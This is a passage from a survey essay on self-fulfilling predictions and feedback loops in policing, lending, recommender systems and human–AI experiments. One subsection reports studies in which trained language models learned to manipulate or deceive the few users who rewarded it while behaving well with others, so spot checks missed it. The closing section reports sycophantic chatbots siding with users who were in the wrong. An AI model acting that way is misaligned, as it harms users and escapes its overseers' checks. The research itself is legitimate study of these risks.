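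The heating example shows another limit. A bed affects mainly the patient who gets it, but the benefit of joining a heating network depends on how many others join, which the forecast influences. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, makes a similar point about banks. An economist might correctly say that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. Repeating this on television could make the true conditional statement false, by making customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5% would be enough to start a run. Similarly, if the heating company published its entire table, it would have to predict how the town would react to the table.

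### Influencing people on purpose

If a forecaster can't avoid influencing people, may the forecaster use that influence deliberately? The recent argument about this began with COVID-19. Far fewer cases occurred than some models predicted, partly because people responded to the predictions by staying at home. In 2021, Philippe van Basshuysen and three co-authors argued that such a model could count as a success if it had helped to reduce infections. However, they allowed this judgement only after the event, and did not think scientists should build or choose a model for its influence.

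In a 2022 reply quoted by Ortmann, Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard wrote that influencing people "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Social distancing has harms as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is worthwhile. They think scientists who publish an unlikely worst case to frighten the public make that decision for everyone else. Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to estimate what would happen under each policy and leave the choice to others, which is close to Zezulka and Genin's position.

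Ortmann takes the objection seriously and distinguishes several wrongs that it covers. Suppose the heating company publishes a forecast of 80% because it wants more customers. It hides what it is doing and takes a decision that belongs to the town. It also misrepresents the town by presenting 80% as a fact about households that would be true without the forecast. Finally, it imposes an outcome on residents who may not want it.

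Some deliberate influence involves none of these wrongs. Economists who design an auction for a government use models to shape how people bid, but they do so openly and with the government's authority. Ortmann therefore rejects Winsberg and Harvard's "never". The heating company could likewise explain that both forecasts would come true and ask the town council which to publish. King and Mertens argue that a forecast stops being a real prediction once everyone knows that someone chose it in order to make it come true. They may be right about the word "prediction", but an openly chosen forecast of 80% could still come true, because each household would still want to join if it expected the others to.

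Ortmann also defends some influence that people haven't agreed to. His example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe this model describes climate policy, they may give up cooperation and so make it true. Researchers who discover this can keep using the model, say nothing or switch to another model. Each choice affects what governments do, and researchers can't ask everyone on Earth for permission. Ortmann concludes that acting on other people's behalf is sometimes unavoidable, and that at least one of the choices must then be justifiable.

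The argument shows that scientists may sometimes have to make such a choice, but not that it is acceptable to hide it. Ortmann doubts that the short summary of a climate report has room to explain its own likely effects, although a sentence or two might be enough. The example also assumes that the tragedy of the commons model is self-fulfilling. Ortmann finds the philosopher Matthew Kopec's case for this convincing, but governments have many other reasons not to cut emissions, and it would be hard to measure how much the model adds to them.

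The philosopher Donal Khosrowi has proposed a stricter rule, that modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they want. Ortmann objects that this may require scientists to ignore effects they can foresee. In the heating example, the rule would stop the forecaster from choosing 80% out of enthusiasm for the network, but it wouldn't provide any other basis for choosing between 80% and 20%.

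### Concentrated power

Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* shifts attention from the forecaster's intentions to the forecaster's power. He uses "performative power" to mean the capacity of a scientific claim to change what it describes, a broader sense than that of the formula in the previous section. This capacity depends on how many people hear the claim, whether they believe it and whether it matters to them. A famous economist could ruin a bank by predicting that it will fail, while the bank would probably survive the same prediction from an unknown blogger.

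On this view, influence is dangerous only when it is greater than the quality of the evidence warrants. Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to negative economic growth. Governments around the world cited it to justify spending cuts. In 2013, the graduate student Thomas Herndon and two co-authors reported a spreadsheet error and other flaws that seriously weakened the result. By then, several other economists had published similar findings, which probably made the claim more influential. Van Basshuysen wants universities, journals, the press and governments to share responsibility for preventing such concentrations of power, for instance by consulting a wider range of experts.

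He thinks Winsberg and Harvard blamed influence in general for harm that comes from powerful but poor science. Breaking up a concentration of power might even increase the total influence of science. For example, if one prominent group had been playing down a danger, the public might react more strongly once it heard from other groups.

However, van Basshuysen's definition of concentrated power applies only to poorly supported claims, and either of the heating company's forecasts would be exactly right. A company whose forecasts everyone believed could keep the town at 20% for decades without holding concentrated power in his sense. To criticise the company, he would have to rely on another part of his account, in which scientists are responsible for harm they can foresee and the public has a say in which effects are desirable. Competition might not help. If a rival published 80% and households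 went by the average of the two forecasts, half of them would join, and both forecasts would be wrong by 30 points.

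## Computer simulations of policing, lending and recommendation

Researchers use computer simulations because they cannot run the same city twice, once with a prediction model and once without it. They write a rule for how people, or the records about them, respond to a prediction, and a program repeats the cycle of prediction, response and retraining many times. The theorems about retraining hold for any response that meets certain conditions, but a simulation needs a specific response with numerical values. Researchers usually have to assume those values, because data collected before anyone acted on the model can rarely supply them.

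### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol was one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the algorithm PredPol had published on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California.

The algorithm comes from research on earthquakes, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely. As Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains, it divides the city into squares, which were 150 metres across in the Oakland study, and predicts a crime rate for each one:

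rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω*e*^(−ω*t*)

Here μ is the square's background rate and *t* is the time since each crime. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω. Summed over all later days, the increase equals θ, which is the predicted number of further crimes that each crime sets off. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because its only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes.

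To check the police records against an independent measure, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. By this estimate, people used drugs at a similar rate all over Oakland. Yet the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, as in other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

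The simulated patrols had no effect on the records, so that result involved no feedback. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other squares grew much wider than in the first run. This second result depends on the 20% figure. Lum and Isaac thought some increase plausible because officers may be under pressure to make arrests, but they had no measurement of it.

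Lum answered critics of the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both researchers had worked. Some had objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so the number of users living in an area is a poor guide to the amount of drug crime there. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey. If police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, even records that start out perfectly representative will become unrepresentative.

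Other critics said that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist offered San Francisco's police such forecasts. But the researchers chose drugs mainly because they could compare the arrests with a health survey. As the news organisation The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not examine any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

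### Patrols drawn from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the same loop to a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with the area where the crime happened. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide which area to patrol, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball with the same label goes into the urn.

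Suppose the areas have equal crime, the officer finds a crime on every visit, and the urn starts with three A balls and two B balls. The chance of going to A on the first day is 3/5, or 60%. If A comes up, the urn then holds four A balls and two B balls, and the chance rises to 67%. If A comes up again, it rises to 71%, and if B comes up on the third day, it falls to 62.5%. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so A's share eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Because A started with one extra ball, it has a 69% chance of ending up with more than half the patrols for good.

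When crime rates differ, the share no longer settles at a random value. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 20% of visits to A and 30% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would send 60% of them to B. The urn below starts in that proportion, with four A balls and six B balls. To simplify the arithmetic, each round covers 100 visits and uses average results.

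| Round | Visits to A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Balls afterwards | B's share of the next visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 and 60 | 8 and 18 | 12 and 24 | 67% |
| 2 | 33 and 67 | 7 and 20 | 19 and 44 | 70% |
| 3 | 30 and 70 | 6 and 21 | 25 and 65 | 73% |

B has 1.5 times as much crime as A and gets 1.5 times as many visits, so in the first round it produces 2.25 times as many records. The urn model uses those records as if they measured crime alone. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually approaches 100%, even with crime rates of 10% and 11%.

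The drift can be very slow. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, and ten balls of each kind at the start, it would take roughly 290,000 visits on average for B to start getting twice as many as A. The drift is faster when crime rates are further apart or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that trains only on recent records. They used Oakland figures for the area with the most recorded drug crime and for another area chosen at random. The first had 609 recorded incidents and the second had 7, but estimated drug use justified sending only 61% of patrols to the first. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrols approached 100%.

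Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. In the table's example, if residents reported crime at the true rates and the police gave both kinds of record equal weight, B's share would settle at about 65%, still above the correct 60%.

The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball has the other area's label. If *p* is the share of A balls, and *a* and *b* are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area, then

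chance of adding an A ball = *p* × *a* × (1 − *p*)

chance of adding a B ball = (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p*

Both lines contain *p*(1 − *p*), so new balls are added in the ratio *a* to *b* whatever the urn holds. In the first round of the table, the officer would keep the records of 60% of the 8 crimes in A and 40% of the 18 in B, giving 4.8 and 7.2, the correct ratio of 40 to 60. Dividing the crimes found in each area by the number of visits would have the same effect without discarding any records.

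A police force could filter its records in this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulations, each covering a year. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, the share stayed around the right level but was still noisy.

The correction works only if the chance of finding a crime on a visit reflects how much crime the area has. If two areas had equal crime but officers in B searched twice as many people and found twice as much crime, the corrected urn would still send two thirds of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might then fail. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If real patrols prevented enough crime, a heavily patrolled area would produce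 fewer records per visit, and the loop might weaken or reverse.

### Loans and later credit scores

In the urn, only the records change, but loans also change the people who receive them, since a borrower who repays builds a better credit history and one who defaults damages it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulated lending to test whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group help it. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, with the repayment rates of white and Black borrowers at each score. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused leaves it unchanged.

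A borrower with a probability *p* of repaying can therefore expect a change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank makes money on average when *p* is above 80%. A bank that seeks only profit therefore turns down people whose *p* is between two thirds and 80%, although they would probably have gained from a loan.

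To see how far a bank could relax its standards, suppose 100 people in a disadvantaged group apply. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans made | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable policy) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.8 |
| 80 | +1.5 |
| 100 | −6.0 |

Liu and colleagues compared the profit-maximising policy with two fairness rules. The first requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, and the second requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, the first rule lowered the average score of Black borrowers, as in the bottom row of the table, but the second did not. Black people made up 18% of the simulated population, so the bank's profit depended mostly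 on white borrowers, and the most profitable approval rate for them was too high for a group with lower scores. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent cautiously to both groups, and neither rule lowered Black borrowers' average score.

The harm depends on the assumption that a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. If both changes were 75 points, lending to all 100 people in the example would raise the average score by 21 points instead of lowering it by 6. The simulation also covers only one round of lending and assumes that refusal is harmless, though it may harm someone who needs a car to get to work. Liu and colleagues add that fairness rules are more likely to help a group if the bank underestimates how well that group repays. They conclude that a bank with a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers would do better to aim directly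 at improving the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit.

A fairness rule can even benefit the lender if borrowers return for another loan. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows when this happens. Suppose a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, so that the bank in the earlier example just breaks even, and repaying would raise the chance of repaying the next loan to 85%. The second loan would then earn the bank an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults on the first loan, the bank refuses the second and loses nothing more. Making the first loan is therefore worth an extra 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 times that profit to the bank. The borrower's score also rises on average, because 80% is above two thirds.

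Valdrighi and colleagues ran simulations with the same credit data that Liu and colleagues had used. They found that a lender who gave fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that was no worse for either side and better for at least one. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because lending to a few more people just below the break-even point can help everyone, even though lending to many people well below it can hurt them.

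The result looks less reassuring if the lender counts every wrong decision as a loss, including refusing someone who would have repaid. Such a lender can also gain when borrowers default, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes them easier to refuse correctly. The school in the earlier example likewise made its predictions more accurate by telling every pupil to expect to fail. A lower error rate for the lender is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

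### Restaurants and music

Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommender systems in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). They created simulated users with fixed tastes and retrained several common kinds of recommender on the choices those users made. The users' choices became more alike than their tastes warranted, and they didn't enjoy what they chose any more than before. Since their tastes never changed, the cause was probably what the system showed them. If the system never shows a user an obscure song that would suit them, the user can't choose it, and the system gets no evidence that it should recommend the song.

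Unlike songs and films, restaurants have limited room, which diners share with one another. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used phone location data from late 2016 and early 2017 to simulate between 4,000 and 8,000 residents in each of four areas: Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Residents keep the real dates and lengths of their trips, but on every trip for food they go to one of up to 20 recommended places within a realistic distance. A full place drops off the list until the following week. The simulation runs for about three years, and the algorithm retrains each week on the previous four months of visits.

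To isolate the effect of retraining, Weng and colleagues also ran each algorithm after training it only once, on the real visits. They measured how evenly a person's time at these places was spread over company from four income groups:

segregation = ⅔ × the sum, over the four groups, of |the group's share of the company − ¼|

The score is 0 if all four groups have equal shares and 1 if a person meets only one group. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give a score of 0.27. The average for real visits in Boston was 0.291. The table gives the Boston results. Accuracy is measured from 0 to 1 and is higher when an algorithm ranks the place a person really visited nearer the top.

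| Basis for ranking places | Accuracy | Segregation, trained once | Segregation, retrained | Places with no visits, trained once | Places with no visits, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.353 | 15% | 46% |
| Similarity to places the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 5% | 21% |
| Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 19% | 62% |
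| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 12% | 47% |

The more accurate of these four algorithms left people more segregated in all four areas, but only the most accurate one clearly raised segregation above its real-life level, by 15% to 21%. It sends people back to their old favourites, which predicts well where they would have gone anyway. Retraining then strengthens the habit, because each return visit raises that place's ranking. This feedback accounted for about three quarters of the extra segregation. The two least accurate algorithms mixed people more than in real life, but they did so by crowding them into the same places, so many other restaurants lost all their simulated customers.

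Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the places that ended up with no visits. A restaurant that nobody visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the algorithm can't recommend it again. Most of these places were in neighbourhoods that already had few visits, and poorer areas lost somewhat more than richer ones. A test on stored visits would detect none of this. A company that chose its algorithm only for its accuracy on that test would pick the one that segregates people most, and that choice would affect who eats with whom.

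However, switching from the first algorithm in the table to the second reduces both problems and loses only 4% to 5% of accuracy in each area. Weng and colleagues also tested a small change that moves less popular places up the list. In Boston, with the loss of accuracy limited to 15%, this change cut the number of places without visits by more than half under every algorithm and reduced segregation under three of the four.

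The size of these effects depends on the assumption that people follow a recommendation on every food trip. When Weng and colleagues lowered this to between 25% and 75% of trips in Boston, the algorithms still ranked in the same order on segregation, but fewer places went without visits. A place without simulated visits would not necessarily close, because the data for each area also include at least 65,000 other people, whose real visits the simulation leaves unchanged.

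In both of these simulations, people's tastes stay the same. Samsun Knight, a marketing researcher at the University of Toronto, dropped that assumption in an economic model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Knight assumed people enjoy a style more as they get to know it, up to a peak, and then tire of it.

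A hypothetical listener would now rate a jazz track 7 out of 10, and would rate jazz one point lower after each play. The same listener would rate a first folk track 3, and the next three 5, 7 and 9. A system that always picks the track with the higher current rating will play jazz four times, for a total of 22 points. Four folk tracks would have totalled 24, and the listener would have gained a taste for folk without tiring of jazz. The system's predictions are all correct, and the listener's choices appear to confirm that jazz was the right pick.

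In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes left people better off because the mistakes introduced variety, while too much error made things worse. Salvador notes that a platform could also add variety on purpose. The result follows from Knight's assumptions that enjoyment rises and then falls, and that the system looks only at the next choice. Knight did not study real subscribers, but proposed a test comparing playlists chosen by algorithms with those chosen by human editors.

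### Training that rewards changing people

Knight's system changes tastes by accident, and the change makes its users harder to please. Other researchers have asked when training will favour a system because it changes people in ways that make them easier to predict or satisfy. Ordinary training on a fixed set of past data does not reward this, because the model cannot alter those data.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed how a system can be rewarded for changing its audience without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs two copies of a news recommender. One shows a variety of stories, keeps a varied audience and predicts 60% of clicks correctly. The other shows mostly celebrity gossip, so readers who want other news leave, and it predicts 80% of the remaining clicks correctly. If the company keeps whichever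 copy has predicted better after several months, it will keep the one that drove readers away.

Krueger and colleagues created this kind of selection with meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts the learning algorithm according to its results. In their toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners gained accuracy by changing the mix of users or their interests. The researchers countered this by repeatedly swapping the learners between groups of users, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests, but it would be harder to apply where a single system serves everyone.

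The incentive is more direct when developers train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained such systems on simulated users whose preferences could change. They used records of past interactions to estimate, before release, how each system would shift users' preferences. They then penalised shifts that strayed too far from a baseline they considered safe, such as how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. The penalised systems avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. But developers have to decide which baseline is safe, and they can't do that by measuring accuracy. The method also needs records that show how preferences respond to recommendations, which were easier to get from simulated users than they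 would be from real ones.

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues moved from recommenders to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by a language model. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to it, even when only 2% of users did. They learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Extra safety training and filtering out bad replies with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

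That result depends on an assumption Williams and colleagues built into the simulation, that some users approve of replies that harm them. It shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of such users. The simulation can't show how many real users would reward such replies, or how strongly.

### From a possible mechanism to a measured one

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. In the urn model, patrols become concentrated in one area even though the officer is honest, has no prejudice and starts with perfect records. Good data and fair-minded police are therefore not enough to prevent runaway feedback, unless the model omits something that would prevent it. Simulations can also separate causes that are mixed together in real records. Weng and colleagues could simulate the same residents over the same three years with and without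 retraining, which no city could do.

But a simulation can't show how strong the mechanism is in the real world, and the direction it predicts is sometimes wrong. According to Weng and colleagues, several simulations found that recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied overall. A randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse. The simulations may have been right about the systems and users they described, but Spotify's listeners evidently behaved differently.

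Checking a simulation against the world often requires data that only a company or a public agency holds. The Markup reported in 2021 that there had been few independent studies of predictive policing software, because its makers had not released their raw data. Even so, the simulations show what to measure: how many more crimes officers record in a place when they visit it more often, how much a default lowers a borrower's later chance of repaying, and how often people go to a restaurant an app suggests when they would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

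## Laboratory and online experiments with people and learning systems

Experiments can measure how people respond to a prediction, which researchers have to assume in a simulation. Researchers randomly assign people to see different predictions and compare what they do. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so the predictions probably caused any large difference in behaviour between them.

### Download counts in an online music market

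*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind, which used no machine learning. The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download count starting from zero.

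A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random groups of visitors who saw no counts, which suggests that quality alone did not decide a song's success. Popular songs also took a larger share of all downloads in all eight worlds than among the visitors who saw no counts. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among those visitors. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

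The first version of the site showed the songs in a random order. In a second version, visitors who saw the download counts also saw the songs sorted by them, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. A list sorted by past downloads is about the simplest recommender system. However, the second version can't separate the appeal of popular songs from the advantage of being at the top of the page. Salganik and colleagues note that their visitors took part only once and couldn't discuss the songs, so they expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

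In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later falsified the counts to invert the popularity ranking in a market with 12,207 participants. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. The experiment meets the requirement that follows from Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the researchers changed the belief without changing the songs.

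Researchers still use the design. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) replaces the human visitors with language models whose recommendations accumulate and influence later choices. This feedback arises without retraining. The paper suggests mixing people and models as a next step.

### From slightly biased people to a more biased model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a loop that included a learning algorithm. First, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

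The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. It classified 65% of the sets as more sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. The bias therefore came from the data, as LeCun's first post would suggest, but training made it about five times as large.

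To find out why, Glickman and Sharot made two more sets of training labels, both with 53% marked "more sad". In the first, the labels were correct except for 3% they had switched, and the network again answered "more sad" 53% of the time. In the second, the labels were random, and the network answered "more sad" every time. The faces don't help to predict random labels. A model that always answers "more sad" then matches 53% of the labels, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time matches only about 50%, so the most biased model scores highest in training. The participants' own judgements were right only 63% of the time, so the labels they gave the network were noisy as well as slightly biased.

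In the next stage, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" half the time. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their first answers also shifted, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first 50 of these sets to 61% in the last 50.

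Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A second group of participants saw the original judgements and then judged new sets, and a third group saw the second group's answers. The researchers also ran two versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from, again with 50 people in each.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
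|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 51% | 61% |
| Network | Another person | 51% | 55% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% |
| People | Another person | 51% on average | No clear change |

Both the answers and the label affected how biased participants became. But comparing the first and last rows is not a fair test of whether people resist bias from humans better than bias from a network, because the human partners were less biased to begin with, answering "more sad" 55% of the time compared with 65% for the network. The second row is more informative on this point, since participants who thought the network was a person still became more biased, but less so than those who knew it was a network.

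Glickman and Sharot also did not train a second network on the judgements of people influenced by the first, so the data can't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a group of moving dots was going to the right, and worked with three programs whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. People's own estimates became more accurate when they worked with a program that was always right, with the average error falling from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With a program that overestimated by 25 points on average, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equally large influences from both.

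To test a system in everyday use, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants then looked at six faces at a time and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Picking a face has no consequences, unlike hiring, but *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a similar result in simulated hiring decisions, where people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

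### People who know that they are training a system

Developers who train a model on people's choices usually assume that those choices show what people ordinarily do. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything, so turning down a low offer costs money. The researchers told only some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

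WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of between $1 and $6. In all five, participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars.

An invented example shows how this could affect a model. Suppose everyone accepts $5 out of $10, but 30% of people ordinarily reject $2, and 50% reject it when they know they are training an AI. A proposer who offers $2 to ordinary players keeps $8 from 70% of them, an average of $5.60, which is more than the $5 from an even split. A model trained on the choices of people who knew they were training an AI would put that average at only $4. A system designed to earn as much as possible would therefore offer $2 if it learned from ordinary players and $5 if it learned from people who knew.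 Testing the system's model on held-out choices from the people it learned from wouldn't reveal the difference.

In this case people appear to influence the model on purpose, but Kool told the university that the team had not asked participants about their motives. Participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour, and the situation may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that behaviour changed than that people were trying to teach the AI to be fair.

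WashU reports that participants kept insisting on fair splits even after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. If that habit lasted, data that misrepresented people's earlier behaviour would come to describe their current behaviour fairly well.

### People who see their own score

Laws increasingly require organisations to tell people when an algorithm has scored them, so that they can challenge the result. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, asked whether seeing the score changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Their 566 participants played borrowers in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money, each worth 10 US cents, or hand them to the borrower, who would then receive 30. The borrower decided how many to give back and could keep everything without penalty.

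A model trained on data from 1,048 earlier players used questionnaire answers to predict whether each borrower would repay more than 10 units. It was right 63% of the time on test data. Before learning their real score, borrowers said how much they would repay if it was high and how much if it was low. Bauer and Gill then paid them according to the answer that matched the real score. This let them observe how the same person would respond to a correct and an incorrect prediction, which they say would be virtually impossible in ordinary lending or hiring.

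Borrowers who received no prediction repaid an average of 12.15 units. The others gave these answers:

| Who saw the model's prediction | Average repayment after a high score | Average repayment after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower and investor | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Borrower only | 13.22 | 10.45 |

Repayments tended to move closer to whichever score was shown. When both players saw the score, the investor made a profit on average after a high score and a loss after a low one, even though the borrowers were the same people. This is similar to the heating company's case, except that there either forecast, 20% or 80%, would have come true, while here the score only made the matching outcome more likely.

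Borrowers repaid almost as much when only they had seen a high score as when the investor had seen it too, so learning the score seems to explain the increase in repayment. Bauer and Gill attribute it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A low score had a further effect when the investor also knew it. The borrower could then reason that the investor had gone ahead despite the warning and couldn't be expecting much back. Bauer and Gill call this "moral wiggle room".

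Other borrowers were told that the predictions they received came from human experts. When an investor had invested despite a low score, repayments moved towards the score only if it came from an algorithm. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers attribute different motives to an investor who overrules an expert than to one who overrules an algorithm.

The gap between 13.45 and 9.13 units is worth about 43 cents, and people might behave differently with a real loan. Asking for both answers side by side may also have encouraged borrowers to make them different. Even so, the experiment identifies a drawback of openness. A lender who tells a customer about a mistakenly low score lets them object, but may also make the score more accurate.

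### Chatbots that take the user's side

Many people now ask chatbots for personal advice, and chatbots tend to agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models approved of what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes a case in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

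Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the person had done. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

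| Difference between endorsing and disapproving replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

People who had chatted with the endorsing version also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants who were told that the reply came from a person rated it more highly than those who were told it came from AI, but it affected their judgement of the conflict no more. In Glickman and Sharot's task with the faces, by contrast, the label changed how much people learned from the answers. People may have had little basis for judging a blur of faces and so relied more on what they believed about the source.

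The main weakness is the comparison group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table therefore combines the effects of flattery and of being told off, and can't show how large each one is. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The live experiment also excluded more than half of the people who signed up, mostly because they couldn't recall a conflict similar enough to the examples. It measured what people said they would do, and didn't check whether they later apologised.

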